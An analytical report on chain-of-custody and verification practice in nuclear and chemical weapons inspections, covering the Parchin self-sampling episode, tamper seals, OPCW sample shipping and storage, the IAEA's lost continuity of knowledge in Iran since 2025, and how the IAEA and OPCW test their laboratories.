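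The samples were taken at Parchin in the days before 20 September 2015, when Director General Yukiya Amano and his deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, visited the building. They found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. The next day, Amano (2015) confirmed in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that "the Iranian side played a part in the sample-taking process by swiping samples".

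Accounts differ on whether IAEA inspectors were present when Iranian technicians took the samples at Parchin. Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts would be there to observe and oversee the technicians. But a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iranian experts had done the work "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", as The Jordan Times reported. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes inspectors directing the sampling without being physically present. Amano spoke of "monitoring", which could mean supervision in person or remotely, but the evidence leans towards remote supervision.

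Three Republican congressmen, including Mike Pompeo, objected to Iran's right to "self-inspect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015), an Associated Press report. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, objected more narrowly that he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had used its own staff to collect environmental samples.

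Varjoranta replied that the IAEA had let inspected countries' nationals take samples more than 40 times. He did not say that any of those countries was suspected of weapons work, so this does not contradict Heinonen. The safeguards he listed are a better answer. They included video and still cameras, satellite tracking of the sampling, IAEA agreement on the sampling points, a risk assessment, peer review and strict step-by-step adherence to the procedure. Amano said that the IAEA could confirm the integrity of the process and the authenticity of the samples. The White House said that the result disproved the critics' claims. Outsiders had to rely on the IAEA's own account of how well the monitoring had worked.

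Rauf (2016), a former IAEA official, gave the fullest technical defence in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*. He argued that Iranian technicians could take the swipes without compromising them, and that Iran had a fair reason to insist on this because inspectors had in a few cases carried traces from one country to another on their clothing. But his argument assumed that inspectors would stand in direct line of sight, film the work, supply the swipe kits and seal the bags themselves. He also suggested leaving one sealed bag at the IAEA's office in Iran in case of a dispute. If the Iranian spokesman was right, inspectors did not have a direct line of sight. The draft does not make clear who supplied the cloths.

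Some custody steps survive in either case. The IAEA still approves the sampling points, and once it holds a sealed bag, shipping and laboratory analysis proceed as usual. The steps between the unopened kit and the closed seal are the vulnerable ones:

| Custody step | Inspectors watch in person | Inspectors watch by camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting with a clean cloth | They open an IAEA kit at the sampling point | Footage can show the kit opening, if the IAEA supplied it |
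| Wiping the right surface | They see where and how firmly the technician wipes | Footage shows the place, but pressure is hard to judge |
| Preventing a swap before sealing | They seal the bag at once | Any moment out of view is a gap |
| Checking the technician for dust | They can take a swipe of the technician's clothing | The technician has to take that swipe on camera |

Satellite tracking adds little here, because its signals are weak indoors and all seven samples from Parchin came from inside one building. Continuous video matters much more, because a technician who wanted a clean result would only need to wipe lightly, or to wipe a freshly painted patch beside an old crack. The IAEA's approval of each sampling point makes this harder, provided the video shows the point clearly.

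### What the Parchin samples showed

Despite these opportunities, the samples from Parchin contained particles of man-made uranium. A footnote in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported them, according to *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) by FDD, a Washington research group critical of the nuclear deal. "Man-made" means that someone had processed the uranium, which also occurs naturally in soil.

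*Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work* (Solomon, 2016, Wall Street Journal) reported that there were two particles. Obama administration officials considered them consistent with other evidence linking the site to Iran's past weapons programme, but the particles did not change the US intelligence conclusion that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. FDD's version of the same report is stronger. In it, officials say the particles "likely" related to weapons work. "Consistent with" is the safer reading, because two particles could have arrived in many ways.

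If Iranian technicians did the wiping with no inspector in the room, Iran could not easily claim that an inspector's clothing had contaminated the samples. But the technicians might themselves have brought in dust from another Iranian site. A swipe of their clothing would have tested for this, though Varjoranta did not list one among the safeguards.

The absence of more particles is harder to interpret. Rauf maintained that no state could be confident of erasing every trace of nuclear material from a place where it had been used, but Amano said that extensive work at the location since early 2012 had undermined the IAEA's ability to verify what had happened there. Engineers can also test explosives without any nuclear material, so even nine clean samples would not have ruled out the suspected experiments.

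### What each restriction costs

Restrictions on where and how inspectors look mostly weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted inspectors would find traces at a guilty site 90% of the time and never at an innocent one. If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely beforehand, a clean result should lower the chance of guilt to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If restrictions halve the chance of detection to 45%, a clean result lowers it only to 0.55 / (0.55 + 1), or about 35%. A positive result would be equally strong evidence of guilt in both cases, because these restrictions do not create traces where none existed.

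Iran's limit of seven points inside the building and its control of the cloths made a negative result less conclusive. Restricted software does the same, since a clean screen rules out only the chemicals the program searches for. The American ban on exporting samples also makes a negative result less conclusive, but because of doubt about whether the laboratories would report a positive one.

Positive results are also weaker when samples are analysed only on site. If two laboratories each wrongly report an agent once in a thousand samples, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in a million. A single instrument at the site cannot provide that assurance, however carefully the chemists run their blanks, and a state facing a serious accusation would have good reason to demand a second laboratory.

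A refusal to allow another visit hampers inspectors more than any of these limits, because they normally explain an unexpected particle by going back for fresh swipes. According to Solomon, Iranian officials said the Parchin visit would not be repeated. Without new samples from the building, the IAEA could not find out whether the two particles came from weapons work or from somebody's clothing.

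## Sealing, shipping and storing samples

After inspectors close a sample container, days or weeks may pass before a laboratory opens it, and leftover material may stay in storage for years. Nobody can watch the container all that time, so inspectors rely on seals, signed handovers and checks on the contents.

### What a seal proves

Tamper-indicating seals reveal tampering but do not prevent it. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compares them to the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, which anyone can tear, though the buyer will notice.

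According to the IAEA, inspectors check the enclosure, the seal's identity (whether it is the seal the inspector attached and not a copy) and the seal's integrity (whether anyone has opened it since). If all three checks succeed, probably nobody reached the contents between the sealing and the check. The same checks would apply to a tamper-evident enclosure around a computer.

Inspectors cannot tell from an intact seal what happened before it was closed, including whether someone put the wrong jar in the box. A seal also does not keep a sample cold.

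A seal can fail without tampering. Sandia's experimental Puck seal contains coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour without cause after assembly, and four more did so when the engineers threaded the wire. Others darkened within three or four months until they could be mistaken for tampered seals. The IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to its *Small device big effect*. If 6% of those gave false alarms, as 5 of the 83 prototypes did, inspectors would have about 1,000 a year to explain and could easily miss a real opening among them.

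### The main types of seal

The IAEA uses passive seals, which inspectors have to examine, and active seals, which record tampering electronically.

| Seal | How inspectors check identity | How they check integrity | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metal cap | Compare markings inside the cap and base with the record made before use | Examine the wire, cap and base | Wire on site, the rest at headquarters |
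| Fibre-optic (COBRA) | Compare the pattern of light from the cut fibres with an earlier photograph | Look for any change in the pattern or damage to the loop | On site |
| Electronic (EOSS) | Read the seal's electronic identity | Read its log of when the fibre-optic loop opened and closed | On site or remotely |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | Read the unique etched pattern with a handheld device | Examine the body and wire, with the same device | On site |

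The IAEA has used the metal cap seal, which is made of copper and brass and is no larger than a coin, since the 1960s. The inspector passes a wire around the item and snaps the cap onto the base over the ends of the wire. At the next visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna for examination. The seal therefore needs its own chain of custody, and nobody knows the full result until after the inspector has left the site.

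Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, expected that checking seals in the field would make inspectors' work more timely. The resulting field-verifiable passive seal, which the IAEA presented in 2022, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and closes without tools or batteries. Because inspectors can check it on site, they can measure the material again before leaving if they find a problem. But the IAEA also has to make sure that nobody has interfered with the handheld reader used for the check.

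Electronic seals can also narrow down when they were opened. If an inspector finds a broken metal cap seal after six months, anyone with access during those months could be responsible. The IAEA can compare the time an electronic seal logs with the signatures on the handover record, but it then has to trust the seal's clock and memory.

### Why inspection practice matters

White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals periodically, because an adversary has longer to plan how to defeat a seal that stays in place. They also argue for renewing seal designs, because the longer a design is in use, the longer someone can exploit a weakness in it. The age of the metal cap design is therefore a reason for concern, though not evidence that anyone has defeated it.

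Even a good seal is of little use if nobody examines it closely. Suppose someone has opened 5 of 100 sealed drums, and an inspector would recognise any opened seal they examined. If the inspector examines 10 drums at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 42%. Examining 30 raises it to about 84%. A shipment of samples usually contains few enough containers for the recipient to check every seal.

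### Handing over and transporting samples

A useful handover entry records the seal number, the time, the place and the condition of the container, and is signed by both the person handing it over and the recipient. The recipient has to read the number from the seal itself, because copying it from the form would not check that the seal matches the record.

The OPCW ships samples in containers with fibre-optic seals, and an OPCW escort takes custody of the documents, so couriers don't need clearance to see what is inside. Because the documents are kept apart from the container, anyone who swapped a vial would have to alter records held by someone else to hide the swap.

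Chemical samples are dangerous goods, so ordinary transport rules could stop them at an airport. The air, road and sea regulations contain special provisions for OPCW samples, which the organisation's Director-General can invoke. But even under the air provision, A106, an airline or pilot may refuse to carry the samples.

### The 2003 exercise

*Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), a report by the OPCW's Director-General, describes a British-funded test of these arrangements that the OPCW ran from 23 January to 21 February 2003. Singapore's DSO National Laboratories prepared the sample, an organic liquid. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Protechnik in South Africa and Lawrence Livermore in the United States analysed it.

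The team leader in Singapore asked the Director-General for permission to send the sample abroad, then split it and sealed the vials on 25 January. The container travelled through Luxembourg and reached the OPCW Laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague, at half past midnight on 30 January. It stayed overnight in a secure archive that could be entered only by two people together. In the morning, staff checked the seals and weights of five vials, sent three onwards and kept two.

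The laboratory prepared controls and blanks during the journey. The team leader had described the sample's appearance by secure telephone so that the chemists could make vials that looked the same. Each container sent onward held one real sample, one control and one blank. Coding the samples, which serves a similar purpose, comes at the next stage.

| Laboratory | Journey from Rijswijk | Handover | Days after sealing in Singapore | Report delivered |
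| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dstl | Road and ferry | 1 February | 7 | 19 February |
| Protechnik | Road and cargo plane | 4 February | 10 | 21 February |
| Lawrence Livermore | Road and cargo plane | 7 February | 13 | 18 February |

All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank and found the same scheduled chemical in the real sample. One also found a second scheduled chemical after concentrating the sample heavily. The Director-General wrote that the laboratories had reported within 14 days of receiving the samples, but according to the exercise's chronology, two reports reached him after 17 and 18 days. He may have been counting working days.

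Most of the faults were in logistics and security:

- The Rijswijk laboratory needed guards around the clock for as long as it held real samples.
- The American shipment left three days late because an airport clearance did not reach the carrier in time, and the carrier flew to Los Angeles only twice a week.
- The designated laboratories had not signed secrecy agreements, and the procedure for sending confidential reports to the OPCW needed more detail.
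- Every stopover brought another country's regulations into play.

The Director-General recommended that laboratories sign the agreements, tell the OPCW where they would take over a shipment, and have their reports delivered to him by hand. He also wanted the OPCW's regular examinations of laboratories, called proficiency tests, to include unmarked vials of the real sample, control and blank, as in a real case. For road transport, he suggested that an escort could drive the samples in an OPCW vehicle, which would be cheaper than hiring a contractor.

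That last change might also have improved custody. The containers for South Africa and the United States spent 37 hours at the contractor's headquarters, and the chronology lists no OPCW escort there. The American container then flew to Los Angeles, while its escort had to stop in Washington for entry formalities. For parts of these journeys, the seals seem to have been the only safeguard.

The exercise showed that the route worked for one liquid when there were several weeks to spare and governments helped. It tested the checks on receipt less well, because the organisers did not include a broken seal or a wrong number for the laboratories to catch.

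### When a seal or form does not match

The exercise report contains no procedure for a mismatch, but the records and spare portions suggest a possible one. The laboratory should leave the container closed, photograph it and call the sender. If two digits of a seal number are swapped but the photographs, weight and other entries agree, the likely cause is a clerical error. Both sides can then sign a correction that leaves the original entry legible.

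A broken seal or an unexplained change in weight is more serious. The laboratory could still analyse the vial, but an accused state would have good grounds to reject the result. It would be better to set the vial aside and send a replacement that never travelled in the suspect container, such as one of the two reserve vials that stayed in Rijswijk. For swipes, the IAEA's archived cloth can serve as the replacement.

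### Storing chemical samples

A spare portion helps only if the chemical in it survives. In 2015 the OPCW was keeping the samples from its investigations, including those in Syria, at room temperature or 4 °C. The Director-General asked the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board how long they would last. The Board's recommended conditions vary with the sample:

| Sample | Recommended storage | Expected life |
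| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure nerve agents and nitrogen mustards | Glass, in the dark, at −18 °C under argon | 5 to 10 years |
| Pure sulfur mustards and lewisites (blister agents) | Glass, in the dark, at room temperature | More than 10 years |
| Extracts in the solvent dichloromethane | Glass, in the dark, at 4 °C | Up to 1 year |
| Soil, paint chips and metal fragments | Sealed glass or dense plastic at −18 °C | Up to 6 months |
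| Urine and plasma | Plastic at −80 °C | Up to several years |

Pure chemicals last longest in storage, but inspectors at the scene of an attack mostly collect soil, fragments and wipes. The Board therefore advised laboratories to extract wipes into solvent as soon as possible and store the extract. The extract is a new item in the custody record, and the laboratory should keep a blank of the solvent with the extract.

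How long an agent stays detectable also depends on its starting concentration. Suppose that half the agent in a sample breaks down every month and that the laboratory can detect 10 parts per billion. The agent would stay detectable for about ten months if it started at 10 parts per million, but for only two if it started at 40 parts per billion. If a state demanded a second analysis after a year, failure to find the intact agent would be weak evidence against the first result. The second laboratory would have to look for breakdown products instead.

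A disputing government might struggle to dismiss these recommendations as Western rules. *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman et al., 2018) republished them in a scientific journal, and its co-authors included Board members from Iran, Russia and China. Governments nominate Board members, though the members serve as individual experts.

### A broken record: Iran since June 2025

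The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about uranium that stayed in Iran, and it had no reserve portion to use instead.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

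The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might need. At 60% enrichment, that is about 42 kilograms of uranium, so Iran had more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of even one within a month.

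Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but not to the bombed ones. In its November report, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the stocks at the bombed sites. On 20 November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to a Persian text of a later IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A new war began in February 2026, and in September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

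On 13 November 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that the loss had lasted for more than a year. He said the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The National. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had told the IAEA that monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

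If Iran let the inspectors back in tomorrow, they could measure only the uranium they found. To account for the months in between, they would have to work out:

missing material = stock in June 2025 + production since − losses since − stock found

The first term is well known and inspectors could measure the last, but nobody from the IAEA observed the other two. If Iran presented 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 kilograms would be almost one significant quantity. Iran could attribute the loss to the bombing, and inspectors would have to judge how much uranium might lie under rubble or have escaped from damaged cylinders. If they misjudged by a tenth of the stock, they could miss enough uranium for a weapon.

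Finding all 440.9 kilograms would be much better evidence that nobody had diverted the declared stock, but it would not rule out new production elsewhere. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks, and inspectors have never seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

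Some evidence could narrow the gap. If the IAEA seal on a cylinder is intact, the old measurement of that cylinder would still be valid after the missing months. Inspectors could check Iran's account of the rest against operating records, satellite images, swipes and counts of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). The IAEA plans to re-establish its figures for the stocks from Iran's reports and its own verification, which would give it a new starting point. But its account of the period before that would still be a reconstruction based partly on Iran's records.

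The gap is not evidence that Iran diverted anything. The attacks caused the break and Iran's refusal of access has prolonged it, and an innocent state could have refused for the security reasons Iran gives. But the Board can act when the IAEA cannot verify that nothing was diverted, so the missing record harms Iran whether or not it has moved any uranium towards a weapon.

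## How the IAEA codes samples and tests its laboratories

When a swipe cloth reaches the IAEA's clean laboratory in Seibersdorf, its paperwork still names the place it came from. An analyst who knows that a cloth is from Iran may look harder for enriched uranium than one who thinks it is from Canada, and the analyst's government may prefer a particular result. The IAEA therefore hides the origin before anyone measures the dust. It also mixes samples of known content with the real ones, because even an honest laboratory that doesn't know the origin can make mistakes.

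### From arrival to result

Wagman and the IAEA's *Swipe Check* describe the route of a swipe through the system:

1. Staff replace the label with a code that conceals the country and the site.
2. They screen the cloth with gamma-ray and X-ray instruments, which identify radioactive isotopes and the main elements without damaging it.
3. Information analysts receive the screening results, choose at least two laboratories and write specific instructions for them.
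4. The laboratories measure the dust, often using different techniques at the same time.
5. The results go into a secure database, where IAEA specialists evaluate them.

Evaluators need to know which site a code stands for before they can use a result, so the IAEA has to keep the key to the codes in-house. A vacancy notice for one such evaluator, reposted on the website UN Channel, lists duties including comparing and reconciling measurements from several laboratories, identifying the nuclear activity behind them, and contributing to the evaluation of the state.

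The IAEA also hides the origin of the gram-sized samples it uses to check a facility's accounts. The samples reach the laboratory in anonymous bar-coded containers with a list of the required analyses, according to an IAEA fact sheet (2012).

Relabelling can introduce errors. If someone swaps the codes of two samples, the laboratories will measure the cloths correctly, but the evaluators will attach the results to the wrong sites. A second laboratory will not notice the swap if its cloths carry the same wrong codes. A control sample of known composition would expose the swap only if it was one of the two swapped. In a batch of nine real samples and one control, a random swap of two codes would involve the control one time in five. Having a second person check each old label against the new one would be better protection.

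### Who analyses the swipes

Seibersdorf analyses nearly all of the accounting samples but can analyse at most 20% of the environmental ones, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (2024), by three IAEA officials, Balsley, Humphrey and Baude. Outside laboratories therefore have to analyse at least 80% of the environmental samples, which are the most likely to reveal undeclared work. Their share was already about 80% in 2021.

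The newest official list of these laboratories is in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to its member states. The agency's earlier publications, including its IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* from 2021, show how the network has grown:

| Year | Outside laboratories | Where they are | Environmental samples a year |
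| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 18 | 9 member states | Over 400 |
| 2016 | 19 | 8 member states and Euratom | Over 300 |
| 2021 | 24 | 11 countries | Over 470 |
| 2024 | 25 | 12 member states and the European Commission | About 600 |
| 2025 | 26 | 13 member states and the European Commission | No newer figure |

Balsley and colleagues also reported that the number of samples had doubled in a decade, from about 300, though the sample counts may not all be on the same basis. The 13 states in 2025 were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

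Only some of the network's laboratories handle swipes, and in 2021, 16 outside laboratories did. If outside laboratories took 80% of the samples in both years, their load rose from about 376 samples in 2021 to 480 in 2024. Balsley and colleagues found that samples took a month longer to process on average than in 2019, mainly because the laboratories could not keep up. A new laboratory takes two to five years to qualify. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) still listed more capacity for environmental samples among the agency's 17 top priorities for outside support.

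The delay does not harm the uranium on the cloth, but an extra month gives the operator more time to clean or rebuild the room before inspectors return for fresh swipes.

### How contamination looks in bulk and particle analysis

In particle analysis, technicians vacuum microscopic particles off the cloth and measure the isotopes in individual ones. This usually takes a few days. Bulk analysis dissolves the whole cloth, takes three to four weeks, and gives only totals and an average composition. The IAEA always does particle analysis, but describes bulk analysis as more sensitive.

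Suppose that a cloth picks up 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of natural uranium, and that one particle of 90% enriched uranium, weighing 5 picograms, falls on it from somebody's sleeve. With the natural uranium at 0.71% uranium-235, bulk analysis would give

(71.1 + 4.5) picograms of uranium-235 / 10,005 picograms of uranium ≈ 0.76%.

A good instrument could measure that difference, but the measurement would not show where the extra uranium-235 came from. About 140 picograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4% would produce the same average. If the cloth also held a microgram of natural uranium, the stray particle would barely change the average. Particle analysis could find one particle enriched to 90% among some 2,000 natural ones of similar mass. An evaluator would then know that highly enriched uranium was on the cloth and would have to work out how it got there.

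Contamination inside the laboratory can show up in bulk analysis but not in particle analysis. If the acid used to dissolve the cloth contains traces of uranium, bulk analysis will find extra uranium in every sample, including the blanks. The particle laboratory never dissolves the cloth, so it will find nothing unusual.

| Source of contamination | Particle analysis | Bulk analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
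| One stray enriched particle | One particle unlike the rest | A small shift in the average, or none |
| Uranium in the laboratory's acid | Nothing | Extra uranium in every sample and blank |
| Dust from a cloth handled earlier | Particles matching the earlier sample | A mixture of the two compositions |

This is a good reason to use both methods in separate laboratories, since a fault in one is unlikely to produce a matching fault in the other. A disagreement between their results can also help evaluators find the error.

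### Blind controls

The IAEA tests laboratories both openly and without their knowledge. In its regular comparison exercises, several laboratories, including some outside the network, measure test material. These exercises test whether a laboratory can get the right answer, but not whether it does so in its everyday work. The IAEA therefore also sends blind controls among the real swipes and compares the results with its own standards.

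A control has to look like every other cloth in the shipment, with the same kind of code, bags and instructions. Real swipes are dusty, so the laboratory would probably recognize a spotless cloth as a control. A convincing blank should therefore carry ordinary dust with no enriched uranium or plutonium in it. A positive control needs particles whose composition the IAEA knows in advance, and these are difficult to make at the required size. A paper in the proceedings of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM, 2024) covers the use of an aerosol to produce reference particles containing plutonium, for calibration and quality control in the network's laboratories.

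Neither Wagman nor *Swipe Check* identifies who prepares the blind controls. Seibersdorf seems the most likely, since its staff already pack the clean kits and receive every incoming swipe. Member states supply some of the reference materials. If Seibersdorf makes the controls, someone else should prepare the ones used to test Seibersdorf.

The two accounts also leave out what happens to a laboratory that fails. A sensible response would start with the real samples, because every result since the laboratory's last correct control would be in doubt. The IAEA could have another laboratory analyse the archived cloths from those samples. It could then stop sending swipes to the failed laboratory until the staff had found the cause and passed a new set of controls. Dropping the laboratory altogether would worsen the network's existing shortage of capacity, and replacing it takes two to five years.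 The IAEA therefore has a motive to be lenient, and a state disputing a result would want to know the laboratory's record on the controls.

The IAEA also depends on outside help for quality control. Its 17 top priorities for external support include being able to assure the quality of the network's particle analysis, and Seibersdorf is listed as part of that network. Member states therefore help to pay for the tests of their own laboratories, though the need for support doesn't mean that the present controls are poor.

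### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a laboratory has received 60 blind blanks and has not reported nuclear material on any of them. If it wrongly reported material on a fraction *p* of blanks, the chance of such a perfect record would be

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

At *p* = 5%, this comes to about 4.6%, so a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 5% or more would be unlikely to get through all 60 blanks. The chance is 5% when the rate is about 4.9%, called the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate. The real rate may be far lower, but 60 blanks are too few to establish that.

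For a perfect record, a quick approximation is to divide three by the number of blanks:

| Blanks without a false positive | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

One mistake in the first 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

The difference between a 5% and a 1% false-positive rate matters because inspectors take many swipes. If an innocent site yields ten clean cloths, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% at the higher rate and just under 10% at the lower. The accused state could fairly point this out if the whole case rested on one cloth. Its argument would be much weaker if five of the ten cloths showed the same material, because random errors would rarely agree on the composition.

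Sending one laboratory 300 blanks would take a very long time. The 16 outside laboratories shared about 376 samples in 2021, or roughly 24 each (47 if every sample went to two outside laboratories). If the IAEA added one blind blank for every ten real samples, a laboratory would receive two to five a year and need about 13 to 25 years to reach 60. Giving all 16 laboratories 300 blanks each would require 4,800 cloths, eight times the number of real samples the IAEA collects in a year.

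The IAEA could pool the results instead. At the same ratio, the 16 laboratories together would analyse 60 blanks in about a year and 300 in four to eight years. But the pooled error rate could hide one bad laboratory. If one laboratory had an error rate of 10% and the others made no mistakes, the average over 16 equally busy laboratories would be only about 0.6%. A state that knew which laboratory had analysed its swipes would ask for that laboratory's own record, which would cover few blanks.

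A second laboratory helps more than extra blanks, provided that the two laboratories make their errors independently. Their errors would not be independent if a dirty bench in Seibersdorf had contaminated the cloths before dispatch. Blanks can also detect that contamination if staff unpack and screen them on the same bench as the real swipes.

The same arithmetic applies to positive controls. Finding the material in 60 out of 60 puts the rate of missed detections below about 5%, but only for amounts like those in the controls, because a laboratory that always finds a nanogram may still miss a picogram.

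### What the codes cannot hide

Coding a sample hides which country it came from, but the particles in it may still suggest the country. Samples from few countries other than Iran would be expected to contain particles of 60% enriched uranium, so an analyst who finds them could make a good guess at the source, especially soon after a publicised inspection.

The damage is limited because the analyst can only make this guess after measuring the particle. A dishonest analyst could still alter the report, or add or remove material before a second measurement. The IAEA could make guessing riskier by occasionally sending controls that contain the same unusual material. A laboratory that found uranium enriched to 60% would then not know whether the cloth came from Iran or from the quality-control programme.

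The request may also reveal information about the sample. If the IAEA asks a laboratory to look for plutonium, the staff learn that screening or the IAEA's suspicions already point to it. A request for a quick answer suggests that the sample is important. The IAEA wants to get better at delivering fast results for special and high-priority samples, and it would need to send some controls with the same urgent requests to keep them blind.

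The codes do not hide a sample's origin from the people who hold the key. According to the vacancy notice, the evaluator who reconciles conflicting measurements also takes part in evaluating the state and may occasionally inspect facilities. When one laboratory reports enriched particles and another does not, that person may know which country is involved when deciding which laboratory to believe. An evaluator needs to know what a plant does to interpret its dust, but a state that distrusts the IAEA gets little reassurance from a code the IAEA can read. One evaluator could reconcile the laboratories' results using only the codes, and record the outcome, before anyone opens the key. Depositing a sealed copy of the key with a third party at the start would also make it harder to reassign a code later.

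### A network drawn partly from rivals

All five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises as nuclear powers are on the 2025 list of laboratory hosts, but Iran, Syria and North Korea are not. One of the United Kingdom's two laboratories is at Aldermaston, home of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British nuclear warheads. The other is at Preston, according to the UK National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL, 2026). The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021–2024* lists their routine analysis as a British contribution to the agency. A government in Tehran or Pyongyang could reasonably question a measurement from a rival's weapons laboratory.

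This is partly because the work needs clean rooms, expensive mass spectrometers and people used to handling plutonium. Countries with large nuclear programmes are more likely to have these, but their expertise doesn't make their laboratories neutral.

A better reply is that the host countries include Russia, China and Brazil as well as the United States, so the network as a whole does not belong to one political camp. In 2016, *Swipe Check* named nine host countries, including Russia but not China. However, IAEA analysts choose the laboratories for each sample, and both could be in allied countries. In a serious dispute, the agency could send cloths from the same sample to, say, an American laboratory and a Russian one.

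A rival's laboratory would also have to receive the sample it wanted to falsify, and recognise it. If analysts picked two of 16 laboratories at random, each laboratory would have a one-in-eight chance of receiving a particular sample. Blind controls would do little to catch selective cheating, because a laboratory could report every control correctly and lie only about the one country it cared about. The codes are the main defence against this, and they are weakest when the material is unusual.

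If the laboratory did identify the sample, using a second laboratory would give an innocent state only limited protection. The first laboratory could frame the state by adding an enriched particle to its own cloth, and, as with any pair of swipes, a clean cloth at the other laboratory would not disprove the report. The IAEA would need a third cloth from the archive, or fresh swipes, before it could treat the finding as sound. A second laboratory would be a better safeguard against shielding a guilty state, because if one laboratory left enriched particles out of its report, the other's discovery of them would be hard to dismiss.

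That third analysis could take place at the IAEA's own laboratory in Seibersdorf, which has enough capacity for a few contested samples. The rival government would then have no part in the measurement, but this would not satisfy a state that also accuses the IAEA of bias, as Iran has. Such a state might accept a laboratory in a country it trusts, such as Russia or China, testing an archived cloth with the state's own observers present. Some anonymity would be lost, because everyone would know whose sample it was. But the first laboratories would already have reported their results under the codes, and the new measurement could be compared with theirs.

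## How the OPCW's designated laboratories confirm a result

Like the IAEA, the OPCW depends on government laboratories, most of which belong to defence ministries or military institutes. But it publishes a list of the laboratories and their grades in recent tests, so a state that disputes a finding can see how well the network performs, though not which laboratories worked on a particular case.

### Earning and losing designation

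A laboratory must hold accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. It must also pass proficiency tests, in which the organisers add known chemicals to samples and grade the laboratory on what it reports. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have entered at least three of the last five tests and earned three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*, explained the grades from her position as head of Türkiye's designated laboratory:

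| Grade | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A | The laboratory identifies every added chemical, with sufficient data |
| B | It identifies all but one |
| C | It identifies more than half |
| D | It identifies less than half |
| F | It reports a false positive or an irrelevant chemical, or its report is late or missing |

Each participant receives two sets of three items and has 15 days to analyse them and send its report. One or two of the added chemicals are often missing from the databases, so a laboratory cannot earn an A just by matching spectra against a library.

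A designated laboratory may miss only one chemical in three tests, which is one in 21 if each test has seven chemicals. A laboratory that identified and documented each chemical 95% of the time would meet this standard in about 72% of three-test runs, and one with a 99% rate would meet it in about 98%. A laboratory therefore has to be very reliable to keep its designation for long.

In the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, the OPCW (2026) graded 25 regular participants and gave 12 an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. Each laboratory could have reported seven chemicals, for a total of 175. Together they named 170 but gave sufficient data for only 147. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B named all seven chemicals but lost a point on the evidence for one. A Hungarian military laboratory also named all seven, but had none accepted and got a D.

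This strictness makes sense because the OPCW expects accused governments to examine its evidence, and they could easily dismiss an unsupported identification even if it were correct.

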